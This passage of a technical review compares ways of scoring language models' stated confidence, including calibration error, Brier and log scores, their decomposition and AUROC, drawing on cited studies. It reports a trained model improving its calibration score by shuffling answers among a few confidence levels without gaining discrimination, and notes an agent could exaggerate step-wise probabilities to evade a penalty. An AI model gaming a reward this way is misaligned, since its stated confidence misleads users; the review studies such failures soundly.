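| Agreement among ten samples | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| LACIE | 0.120 | 0.720 | not given |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

LACIE trains a model on how a simulated listener interprets the model's expressions of confidence. The figures for LACIE come from the LACIE paper. The trained probe is a small separate network that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The probe's ECE is slightly lower than that of Rewarding Doubt, but the confidence intervals overlap. Rewarding Doubt is better at separating right answers from wrong ones on this dataset, since its AUROC is higher and the intervals do not overlap. Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more out of 10, but afterwards it used much more of the scale.

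Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the training on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. ECE fell on all of them, from 0.277 to 0.026 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.533 to 0.148 on Qwen-2.5-3B. The probe had lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt on all four models, but Rewarding Doubt had higher AUROC on three.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to give a confidence for each answer on QAMPARI, whose questions have several right answers. ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 and AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.695. Another table in the paper gives 0.106 and 0.727 for what looks like the same setting, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

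Some of the improvement from training on TriviaQA carried over to other subjects. On the medical exam questions of MedQA, the trained model's ECE was 0.115, against 0.448 before training and 0.210 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA, ECE did not improve (it went from 0.282 to 0.293), although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. Bani-Harouni and colleagues take this to suggest that ECE alone is not enough to judge stated confidence.

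These results are good evidence that training on a strictly proper score can make a small model's stated confidence much more useful. They are weak evidence for the log score in particular, because the paper has no model trained on a Brier reward. The 11-point scale also leaves out the region where the two rules differ most, since the model cannot state 99%. The choice of rule does still matter at the top of the scale, where stating 10 instead of 9 gives a higher expected reward only if the answer is more than 97.8% likely to be right under the log reward, compared with 95% under a Brier reward.

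Wu and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a Brier reward and, separately, on a log reward derived by weighting confidence thresholds in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)) and cutting off both ends of the range. They then measured, across all thresholds, how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model withholds answers with confidence below the threshold. On the AIME mathematics problems of 2024 and 2025, the log-trained model improved more (1.32 and 1.35 on a logarithmic scale, against 1.15 and 1.10 for the Brier-trained model), as expected given its emphasis on strict thresholds. The Brier-trained model had better AUROC and smoothed ECE in both years.

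On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, the log-trained model even had the worse log score, 0.722 against 0.527. Stating 50% on every answer would have given 0.693. But Wu and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm for the log reward to make training more stable, so the differences may not come from the rewards.

### Is the penalty too severe?

The usual objection to the log score is that a few answers can dominate it. One wrong answer at 99.9% confidence has a log loss of 6.9, about the same as ten answers at 50% combined. Its Brier loss is about the same as that of four answers at 50%. An evaluator may reasonably not want a model's benchmark ranking to depend on one such answer.

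Whether this is excessive depends on what the confidence is used for. Suppose a company lets software send payments without human review whenever a model states at least 99.9% confidence that the details are right. The company expects at most one wrong payment in a thousand, but if answers at that confidence are right only 99% of the time, it will get ten. That error matters more to the company than confusing 50% with 60%, which would not change any payment. The Brier score penalizes the 50% error far more. The log score also penalizes it more, but the two penalties are much closer (0.020, against 0.014 for stating 99.9% when the truth is 99%).

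The severe penalty is useful only if the grading is reliable enough. Suppose a model's answers are always right, but the grader wrongly rejects 1% of them. The model's expected log loss is then 0.070 if it states 99.9% confidence and 0.056 if it states 99%, so it scores better by matching the grader's error rate. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count a TriviaQA answer as right if its word overlap with a reference answer exceeds a set level. That method is accurate enough to tell 60% from 90%, but probably not 99% from 99.9%. An evaluator who wants the log score for its sensitivity near certainty needs a more exact check, such as a program that verifies mathematical answers.

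## The case for expected calibration error

Many evaluations of language models report ECE or a close variant as their main measure of stated confidence, often without a proper scoring rule. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), who criticize ECE in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, describe it as by far the most common way to measure calibration. Matta and colleagues trace part of the field's focus on calibration to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which found that training on human feedback had worsened the model's calibration.

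### An error in percentage points

The model in the earlier example answered 100 questions. It stated 90% confidence on 60 of them and got 70% of those right, and it stated 50% on the other 40 and got half right. Its ECE is 0.12, which means its stated confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average. Most readers can understand that without any theory. The model's Brier score of 0.25 and log score of 0.736 can't be interpreted this way. A model that states 50% on every question also gets a Brier score of 0.25, even though its confidence carries no information.

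ECE is also easy to combine with accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps have the same sign, and ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. If such a model has 60% accuracy and an ECE of 0.30, its average stated confidence is 90%.

### Reliability diagrams

ECE drops the sign of each gap, so an ECE of 0.12 could mean overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. A reliability diagram shows the direction by plotting each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's lie below it and an underconfident model's lie above it. The example model has one point well below the diagonal, at 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and one on it, at 50%. ECE is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers at each point.

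Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) write in *Smooth ECE* that meteorologists were making tables of this kind by 1920. They think binned ECE has stayed popular, although measures with better mathematical properties exist, partly because people can see its value in the reliability diagram.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, for example, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew reliability diagrams for two related models on TriviaQA. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, had an ECE of 0.129, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason at length before answering, had an ECE of 0.042. Above 60% confidence, the reasoning model's points lay almost on the diagonal. A plot of the number of answers in each bin showed that more than 80% of the chat model's answers were in the top two bins. The reasoning model used more of the scale but rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

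The number of answers at each point in a reliability diagram matters because a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which takes confidence from agreement between samples rather than from stated numbers, includes separate histograms for right and wrong answers under each diagram. Readers can also see how much the two groups' confidence overlaps.

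### Correcting the stated numbers

The diagram also shows how to correct the stated confidence. If answers given at 90% are right 70% of the time, software can replace 90% with 70% before anyone sees it. In the example, this changes the confidence of 60 answers by 20 points and leaves the other 40 unchanged, so the average change is 12 points, which is the ECE. The Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.226 and the log score from 0.736 to 0.644, with no change to the model.

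With finer-grained confidences, an evaluator can instead fit a curve, for example by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. The evaluator has to fit it on answers already known to be right or wrong, and the correction may fail on different questions. Matta and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of a model's confidence on a particular set of questions.

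Developers can often fix bad calibration easily by remapping a model's stated confidence. Remapping can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones among those given 90% confidence, and if it preserves the order of the confidence levels, AUROC doesn't change. Improving the ranking requires better information about each answer. This difference is a good argument for measuring calibration separately.

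Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove or rephrase expressions like "I think" and "maybe" in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning on TriviaQA, then had the model state its answer and confidence again. Accuracy and the Brier score hardly changed (from 72.7% to 72.6% and from 0.157 to 0.154), but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.109 and AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. The model now stated almost nothing but 95% and 65%, and its answers were generally right at 95% but not at 65%. The edit had made the stated confidences less calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which the Brier score alone would not show. Remapping the confidences could repair much of the loss in calibration.

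### Accuracy, ECE and AUROC together

Evaluators often report accuracy, ECE and AUROC together because they inform different decisions. Accuracy is how often the model is right. ECE indicates whether answers stated with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, which matters to someone deciding whether to act on a single answer marked 80%. AUROC indicates how well low confidence identifies wrong answers. A company that can check only a tenth of a model's answers needs this ranking to choose the ones most likely to be wrong.

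In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that every benchmark result should include a calibration score beside the main score, that every major leaderboard should have a column for it, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a methodological gap. They looked at the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. They present this as an illustration rather than a complete survey, and their paper contains no new experiments. Their practical argument is still strong, because calibration measures need only a confidence and a right/wrong judgment for each answer, and most benchmarks already supply the judgment.

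Their main example is less convincing as a case for calibration alone. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. But a model with that accuracy that states 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. The preference therefore also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Users of ECE generally know this. Yoon and colleagues call ECE intuitive, note that it does not capture this separation, and report AUROC to measure it.

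Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, used the three measures to study whether training a model to reason improves its stated confidence. They tested eight open models:

- Three instruct models, trained mainly for general use: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3.
- Two distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B, which learned from 800,000 examples that came mostly from the long reasoning of a stronger model.
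- Three models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning problems: DeepCoder-14B, Skywork-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DeepCoder and Skywork started from the two distilled models, so comparing them shows what the extra training adds.

The models were prompted to reason step by step, then give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The tests covered mathematics, science, logic puzzles and factual recall. The table shows the larger models' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics problems and on SimpleQA, where ECE covers only the questions a model attempted.

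| | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (instruct) | 9.67% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.32% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.28% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B (RL) | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.80% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (instruct) | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
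| DeepSeek-R1 (RL) | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

On AIME, the distilled model beat the instruct model on all three measures. Skywork-32B, which started from the distilled model, was 14 points less accurate than it but had better ECE and AUROC. Someone who needs to know which solutions to trust might well prefer Skywork-32B despite its lower accuracy.

On SimpleQA, the distilled model had a worse ECE than the instruct model and about the same AUROC. Part of the ECE gap comes from which questions the models attempted. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, Qwen2.5-32B declined to answer 2,492 times and the distilled model only 76 times. On the questions that all the 32B models answered, each was about 17% accurate and their ECEs were closer, though the distilled model's was still the worst at 0.640, compared with 0.600 for Skywork and 0.591 for the instruct model.

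Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning improves calibration, even on subjects outside the training. This is plausible, and Yoon and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. But AIME has only 60 problems (each model answered them five times), and some of the fall in ECE follows from higher accuracy.

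### Variants

Researchers have changed the formula in several ways to deal with particular weaknesses.

When a model states 85% or 95% on most questions, most of ten equal-width bins are almost empty, and the accuracy in a bin with three answers is mostly noise. Equal-count bins, which Lin and colleagues used, avoid this problem. *AssertBench* (2025), a benchmark of how firmly models assert themselves, uses bins of 50 answers each. Equal-count bins work less well for stated confidence than for other forecasts, because many answers have exactly the same confidence and have to be split between bins arbitrarily.

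Zeng and colleagues computed ECE with both binning methods for all eight models on six tests, and the two values never differed by more than 0.021. This small difference is expected because the models are overconfident nearly everywhere, so their ECE is close to mean confidence minus accuracy however the bins are drawn.

ECE is 0.06 both for a model that is off by 6 points on every answer and for one that is off by 60 points on a tenth of its answers and calibrated on the rest. Root-mean-square calibration error separates the two because squaring gives large gaps more weight. It is still 0.06 for the first model but 0.19 for the second. It is also in units of probability, and with the same bins it is never lower than ECE. In the 100-question example, it is 0.155, while ECE is 0.12.

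The best-known use of this version is in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues kept questions that leading models had failed, and asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The eight models they tested at launch had accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4% and calibration errors between 73 and 89 points. GPT-4o had the largest error, about what a model would get by stating 92% confidence on every question and answering 2.7% of them correctly.

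Newer models do much better, and calibration error now distinguishes models with nearly equal accuracy. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the second-place model has an accuracy of 46.50% and a calibration error of 20 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in third place, has an accuracy of 46.44% and a calibration error of 51 points. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, but a user who relies on stated confidence has a good reason to prefer the second-place model.

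Other benchmarks have copied the measure, though not always with the same bins. Matta and colleagues used twenty equal-width bins, but *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which has models prove 398 results in theoretical computer science, uses the released code with its bin setting at 40.

**Kernel smoothing.** Binning also means that a small change in stated confidence can cause a large change in ECE. Suppose a model states 50% on every question and gets half of them right, so that its ECE is 0. If it instead states 51% on the answers that are right and 49% on those that are wrong, each confidence changes by only one percentage point. But with ten equal-width bins, the two groups fall on opposite sides of the bin edge at 50%, and ECE rises to 0.49.

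Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a weighted average. At each point t on the confidence scale, they average the residuals z − c, giving most weight to answers with confidence close to t. They then add up the absolute values of these averages across the scale, in proportion to how many answers lie near each point:

smooth ECE at width σ = ∫ from 0 to 1 of | (1/N) Σ K_σ(t, c_i)(z_i − c_i) | dt.

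K_σ is a bell curve of width σ, reflected at 0 and 1 so that all its weight stays between them. A wider curve mixes answers whose confidences are further apart, and Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that widening it never increases the smooth ECE. This lets them set σ to the value at which the smooth ECE equals σ, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a width. In the example, the one-point change raises smooth ECE from 0 to about 0.06 instead of 0.49.

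Smooth ECE keeps the two practical advantages of ordinary ECE. It has its own reliability diagram, with a smooth curve in place of the bars. The bounds proved for it also imply that the predictions could be made perfectly calibrated by moving them, on average, by no more than twice the smooth ECE.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that another measure is called smooth ECE. That measure smooths the outcomes instead of the residuals and uses a fixed width of 0.01, so the two can give different values for the same answers.

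## What proper scores and calibration error each miss

ECE and the Brier score can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. A states 70% confidence every time. B states 90% on 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 50% on the other 50, of which 22 are right.

A's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, so its ECE is 0. B is right 96% of the time when it states 90% and 44% of the time when it states 50%. It is off by 6 points in both groups, so its ECE is 0.06. A has the better ECE, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. B has a much better Brier score, 0.146 against A's 0.21.

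### Murphy's decomposition

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms that show where such a difference comes from.

Group the answers by stated confidence. In group g, let n_g be the number of answers, c_g the stated confidence and a_g the share of answers that are right. The identity for the expected Brier loss holds within each group, with a_g in place of p, so the group's average loss is

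(c_g − a_g)² + a_g(1 − a_g).

The second part depends only on accuracy. Averaged over the groups, it equals z̄(1 − z̄), where z̄ is overall accuracy, minus the spread of the groups' accuracies around z̄. With N answers in total, this gives

Brier = Σ (n_g/N)(c_g − a_g)² − Σ (n_g/N)(a_g − z̄)² + z̄(1 − z̄).

- The first sum is the calibration term, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Murphy called it reliability, which is confusing because a higher value is worse. It is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error for the same groups.
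- The second sum is resolution, which measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from overall accuracy. It lowers the score. It is 0 if every group has the same accuracy, and it reaches its maximum, z̄(1 − z̄), if every group is entirely right or entirely wrong.
- The last term, which Murphy called uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy. It is the Brier score of a model that states its overall accuracy every time.

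For B, the calibration term is 0.06² = 0.0036, because stated confidence is off by 6 points in both groups. The groups' accuracies of 96% and 44% are each 26 points from the overall accuracy of 70%, so resolution is 0.26² = 0.0676.

| | Calibration term | Resolution | z̄(1 − z̄) | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.0036 | 0.0676 | 0.21 | 0.146 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

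B loses 0.0036 through miscalibration and gains almost twenty times as much through resolution. ECE covers only the first of these.

B leads on every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score, which weights users' thresholds equally. This is because none of the users described earlier is better off with A. A user with threshold t loses t by relying on a wrong answer and 1 − t by passing over a right one. Below a threshold of 50%, users rely on every answer from either model, and above 90% they rely on none, so the models do equally well. Between those thresholds, B is always better. At 80%, for example, A's users pass over all 70 right answers, for a total loss of 14. B's users rely on two wrong answers and pass over 22 right ones, for a total loss of 6.

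Jochen Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score splits into terms of this kind. For the log score, the calibration term is the average of D(a_g‖c_g), the resolution term is the average of D(a_g‖z̄), and the last term is H(z̄). B's log score is 0.016 − 0.184 + 0.611 = 0.443, and A's is 0.611. Bröcker also formally defined what it means for one forecaster to be better informed than another, and showed that better information improves the resolution term.

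### Resolution that ECE does not register

A and B are invented, but Raghu and colleagues prove the general point. Their measure, the Trajectory Proper Score, applies a strictly proper score to an agent's estimate of success at each step of a task and takes a weighted average. Early steps count more by default, because a bad estimate there can affect everything the agent does next. The usual alternative, trajectory ECE, reduces each run to one confidence value and then bins the runs.

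They prove that an uninformative forecast can do at least as well on trajectory ECE as the true probabilities. The proof needs only one step and two equally common situations, one where the agent succeeds 20% of the time and one where it succeeds 80% of the time. A forecaster who states the true probability in each situation has an ECE of 0. So does one who always states 50%, because half of all runs succeed. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.25, and the 0.09 difference comes entirely from resolution. More generally, replacing each confidence in a calibrated forecast with the average of its bin keeps ECE at 0 but loses the information in the differences within each bin.

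The theorem establishes a tie, since the true probabilities also get the best possible ECE. The less informative model has the better ECE, as with A and B, only if the better-informed one is slightly miscalibrated, which it nearly always is in practice.

Data from Raghu and colleagues show this. They ran Gemma 4 31B as an agent on several benchmarks and compared its stated confidence with a recalibrated version and with a constant equal to the overall success rate. The table gives the results for 201 runs on Tau2-Bench, which tests conversational agents, and 2,229 on StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. Lower is better for every measure except AUROC.

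| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench, as stated | 0.623 | 0.537 | 0.543 | 6.351 |
| Tau2-Bench, recalibrated | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.243 | 0.679 |
| Tau2-Bench, constant | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.247 | 0.687 |
| StrategyQA, as stated | 0.701 | 0.201 | 0.178 | 0.569 |
| StrategyQA, recalibrated | 0.709 | 0.055 | 0.128 | 0.425 |
| StrategyQA, constant | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.133 | 0.436 |

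On both benchmarks, the constant has the best ECE, while the recalibrated confidence has better proper scores and a better AUROC. The comparison slightly favors the constant, because it comes from the outcomes of the same runs, which makes its ECE 0 by construction. The Brier difference on Tau2-Bench is only 0.004, too small to mean much with 201 runs, so the StrategyQA result is better evidence.

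Training can push a model in A's direction. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on z − (c − z)², the same reward Wu and colleagues used. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. The model used only a few high confidence values and moved its answers among them until its average confidence about matched its accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. So a strictly proper reward doesn't ensure that a model learns to separate right answers from wrong ones, because improving the calibration term alone also raises the reward.

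A model that lacks resolution can also be calibrated on a whole test but miscalibrated on part of it. Matta and colleagues prove this with the subset of wrong answers, but topics illustrate it better, since any confidence above 0% is too high on wrong answers. Suppose half of the 100 questions are on geography and half on chemistry, and both models get 48 and 22 right. B states 90% on geography and 50% on chemistry. A's 70% is 26 points too low on geography and 26 points too high on chemistry, although its ECE on the whole test is 0. Someone who asks A only about chemistry would be badly misled by its stated confidence.

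### What a single Brier score hides

B has the better Brier score but the worse calibration, so a lower Brier score does not mean better calibration. Equal Brier scores do not mean equal calibration either.

In the 100-question example from the start, the model states 90% confidence on 60 answers (42 right) and 50% on the other 40 (20 right), which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A model that gets the same 62 answers right but states 50% every time also scores 0.25.

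| | Calibration term | Resolution | z̄(1 − z̄) | Brier score | ECE | Mean confidence − accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% or 50% | 0.024 | 0.0096 | 0.2356 | 0.25 | 0.12 | +12 points |
| Always states 50% | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.2356 | 0.25 | 0.12 | −12 points |

The two models have the same accuracy, Brier score and ECE, but the first is overconfident and the second is underconfident. The first has a larger squared calibration error, but it also has some resolution, while the second has none. Remapping their confidence would therefore lower the first model's Brier score to 0.226 and the second's only to 0.236.

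The decomposition separates calibration from resolution, but its calibration term squares every gap, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence gives the overall direction, as in the last column, but opposite errors can cancel. For B the difference is exactly 0, because B is underconfident by 6 points at 90% and overconfident by 6 points at 50%. A reliability diagram shows both errors.

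This disagreement also appears in real results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, by Xi and colleagues (2026), compares ways of improving the confidence that Qwen3-14B states on TriviaQA. One remaps the stated numbers by isotonic regression. Another, ConfTuner, trains the model's final confidence on a version of the Brier score. Accuracy was 72.9% with isotonic regression and 73.7% with ConfTuner. Isotonic regression had the better ECE (0.013 against 0.048), while ConfTuner had the better Brier score (0.100 against 0.128) and AUROC (0.913 against 0.825). The 95% intervals don't overlap on any of these three metrics.

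The remapping has the lower ECE, but ConfTuner has the better Brier score and looks like the better choice for most uses. ConfTuner's calibration error is under 5 points, and remapping could reduce it further, but no remapping that preserves the order of the answers could give the other method ConfTuner's AUROC. The remapping also lost its ECE advantage on three other sets of factual questions, where its ECE was 0.274, against 0.125 for ConfTuner.

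### Ranking without a scale

AUROC has the opposite limitation to ECE. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't show whether all of them are far too high.

In Raghu and colleagues' test on Tau2-Bench, the agent mostly stated 90%, 95% or 100% confidence, but only 44.3% of its runs succeeded. They recalibrated these numbers with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to known outcomes. They fitted the curve on half of the runs and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. A stated 90% became 33%, 95% became 34% and 100% became 47%.

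The log score improved by 5.67, about 43 times its standard error, while AUROC changed by about 0.01, well within the noise. AUROC changed only because the two halves used slightly different curves. In a second test, Raghu and colleagues applied five transformations to the stated confidences that preserved their ranking. The log score varied by 5.7, and AUROC did not change.

Most of the improvement in the log score comes from failed runs in which the agent had stated 100%. A failure at 95% has a log loss of only 3.0, but the average loss on failed runs was above 11. The Brier score is less sensitive to these cases, and it still fell from 0.543 to 0.243. This finding is a reason not to rely on AUROC alone when software compares the stated number with a threshold. It gives no reason to prefer proper scores to ECE, which also fell steeply.

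Recalibration removed 0.300 of the original Brier score of 0.543, a little over half. The recalibrated score of 0.243 is barely better than the constant forecast's 0.247. Almost all of the remaining loss is the z̄(1 − z̄) term, so the stated confidence held very little information about which runs would succeed.

Proper scores can also stop rewarding honesty at each step if the evaluator combines several stated probabilities before scoring. Suppose the true probability of success is 50% at the first step and either 70% or 30% at the second. An honest agent's average is then 60% or 40%, and its expected Brier score, computed on that average, is 0.01 worse than the best possible forecast's. An agent that exaggerates at the second step, stating 90% or 10%, gets averages of 70% or 30% and avoids this penalty. This happens even though the Brier score is still proper for the average.

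### Stated confidence against a probe

Xi and colleagues report the decomposition itself. They gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets and sampled ten responses to each question. The models stated their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 100. For comparison, they trained a probe on the model's internal activations just before the answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA training questions and none from the other datasets.

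The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. The remainder is the Brier score minus the sum of the three terms, calculated from the rounded figures.

| Dataset and accuracy | Source | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution | z̄(1 − z̄) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 72.9% | Stated | 0.184 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | −0.003 |
| | Probe | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | −0.001 |
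| EntityQuestions, 26.7% | Stated | 0.455 | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | −0.009 |
| | Probe | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | −0.001 |
| NQ-open, 44.0% | Stated | 0.416 | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | −0.017 |
| | Probe | 0.177 | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | −0.001 |
| SimpleQA-Verified, 6.6% | Stated | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | −0.014 |
| | Probe | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.000 |

On TriviaQA, the probe beats stated confidence by 0.103, and slightly more of this comes from resolution (0.057) than from calibration (0.051). Removing the calibration term would lower the score for stated confidence to about 0.132, close to the 0.128 from the isotonic remapping. The rest of the gap comes from information in the model's activations that is missing from its stated numbers. On the other datasets, most of the gap comes from overconfidence.

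Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe's calibration term is essentially zero and its resolution is higher. That is right for most of the table but not for SimpleQA-Verified. The probe's Brier score on that dataset, 0.076, is the lowest in the table, but stating 6.6% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.062. The probe's score is low mainly because the model is almost always wrong, which makes the uncertainty term small. For Ministral-3-8B on the same dataset, the probe scored 0.116, while constant confidence would have scored about 0.06.

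Resolution doesn't show what kind of distinction a model is making, either. The probe's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.948, but only 0.650 when the probe ranked different answers by Qwen3-14B to the same question. The probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B to state the probe's number as its own confidence. On TriviaQA, the Brier score of its stated confidence fell from 0.184 to 0.092 and AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.928, so training can add resolution that the stated confidence lacked. On the other three datasets, the retrained model had a slightly better average ECE than ConfTuner (0.113 against 0.125) and a slightly worse Brier score (0.147 against 0.136). Part of the Brier gap may come from ConfTuner's lower accuracy.

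### What the bins leave over

The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if every answer in a bin has the same confidence. Xi and colleagues used ten equal-width bins, which put 91% and 99% together. The formula then also has to add the variance of confidence within bins and subtract twice the covariance of confidence with correctness within bins.

The paper puts the remainder for stated confidence at 0.003 to 0.006 and attributes it to the variance, but three of the Qwen3-14B rows have a larger remainder, up to 0.017. The variance also doesn't explain the sign, because it would make the Brier score higher than the sum of the three terms, and the score is lower. If binning is the only cause, the covariance must outweigh the variance, which means that answers stated at 99% confidence were right more often than those stated at 91%, and that the bins hid some of the resolution.

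This problem is easy to avoid with stated confidence, because models write only a limited number of values. If confidence is a whole number from 1 to 100, there are at most 100 groups, and most models use far fewer values. Grouping by exact value removes the remainder entirely. A probe's output is continuous, so it needs bins, but its remainder in this study was never more than about 0.001.

### Small groups make calibration look worse

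Grouping by exact value can leave only a few answers in some groups, and ECE is biased upward when groups are small. Suppose a model states 50% on ten answers and is perfectly calibrated, so each has an even chance of being right. It gets exactly five right only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise there is a gap, and ECE counts gaps in both directions as error. The average gap is

(1/10) · E|X − 5| = 0.5 · 252/1024 ≈ 0.12,

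where X is the number of right answers and 252 is the number of ways to choose five answers out of ten. So a perfectly calibrated model shows an average error of 12 points in this bin. With 100 answers the average gap is 0.04, and with 1,000 it is 0.013. In general it is about 0.8 · √(p(1 − p)/n) for n answers with probability p of being right, unless n is very small or p is close to 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated model whose 100 answers are spread evenly over ten bins has an expected ECE of about 0.10.

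This matters even for the comparison of A and B. If B's answers had a 90% chance of being right in one group and a 50% chance in the other, its expected ECE with 50 answers in each group would be about 0.045. The observed 0.06 is therefore little evidence that B is miscalibrated. A's ECE of exactly 0 would also be lucky, since a model with a true 70% chance of being right on every answer has an expected ECE of 0.036 on 100 questions.

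The bias is largest for well-calibrated models, because chance can only increase a true gap of 0, while for a model that is 40 points overconfident it raises the gap about as often as it lowers it, and the errors cancel. Xi and colleagues saw this when they checked their grading on samples of their TriviaQA responses. The probe's ECE was 0.015 on all 10,000 responses, but between 0.028 and 0.053 in ten random samples of 500. In the sample they checked by hand, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.191, close to its value of 0.178 on all the responses. A small test can therefore understate the advantage of a well-calibrated model over an overconfident one.

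The Brier score does not have this bias, because it is a simple average over answers, although a small sample still makes it noisy. Its calibration and resolution terms are both too high on average, by about a_g(1 − a_g)/n_g in each group, but the two errors largely cancel in the total. An evaluator can correct the calibration term by subtracting a_g(1 − a_g)/(n_g − 1) from each group's squared gap, which reduces B's calibration term from 0.0036 to about 0.0007. B's resolution is too high by a similar amount at most, which is small compared with its value of 0.0676. In a 2013 paper, Siegert derived approximate sampling variances for all three terms of the decomposition, with and without a bias correction. ECE has no equally simple correction, because it takes absolute values rather than squares.

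### Answers without a confidence or an outcome

None of these measures can score an answer if the confidence or the outcome is missing. Qwen3-14B gave a readable confidence in only 72.3% of its responses on NQ-open. The last term of the decomposition differs between the stated and probe rows for the same dataset because the stated rows leave out responses without a readable confidence, and the model was right less often on those responses.

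Agents that run out of steps raise a similar problem. Raghu and colleagues gave their agent 500 online shopping tasks from WebShop. It finished 163, reached the 30-step limit on 145, and produced unreadable output on 192. They excluded the unreadable runs because unreadable output is a sign that a task is going badly. The agent's confidence was nearly the same on the tasks it finished and the tasks where it ran out of steps, although the latter runs were three times as long and the tasks were probably harder.

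Counting the 145 unfinished tasks as failures lowered the average log score of the recalibrated confidence from 0.816 to 0.657, although the agent had not become any better at judging its chances. Its recalibrated confidence was already low, so the added failures received only small penalties. This change of 0.159, due only to which runs were counted, is far larger than the 0.008 difference between recalibrated confidence and a constant on Tau2-Bench.

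## What a proper score guarantees when the model is not optimizing it

The test that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use does not itself give models an incentive to report their uncertainty honestly. The prompt asks only for an answer and a probability, without mentioning the Brier score, and nothing happens to a model that scores badly. Yet they describe the Brier score as "directly aligning incentives with honest uncertainty reporting", which is a common defense of proper scores. The Brier score may still be a good measure there, but it needs a different justification.

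People tend to combine three separate claims under the word "proper": one about agents who want a good score, one about what the score measures, and one about the people who use the stated number.

### The incentive claim

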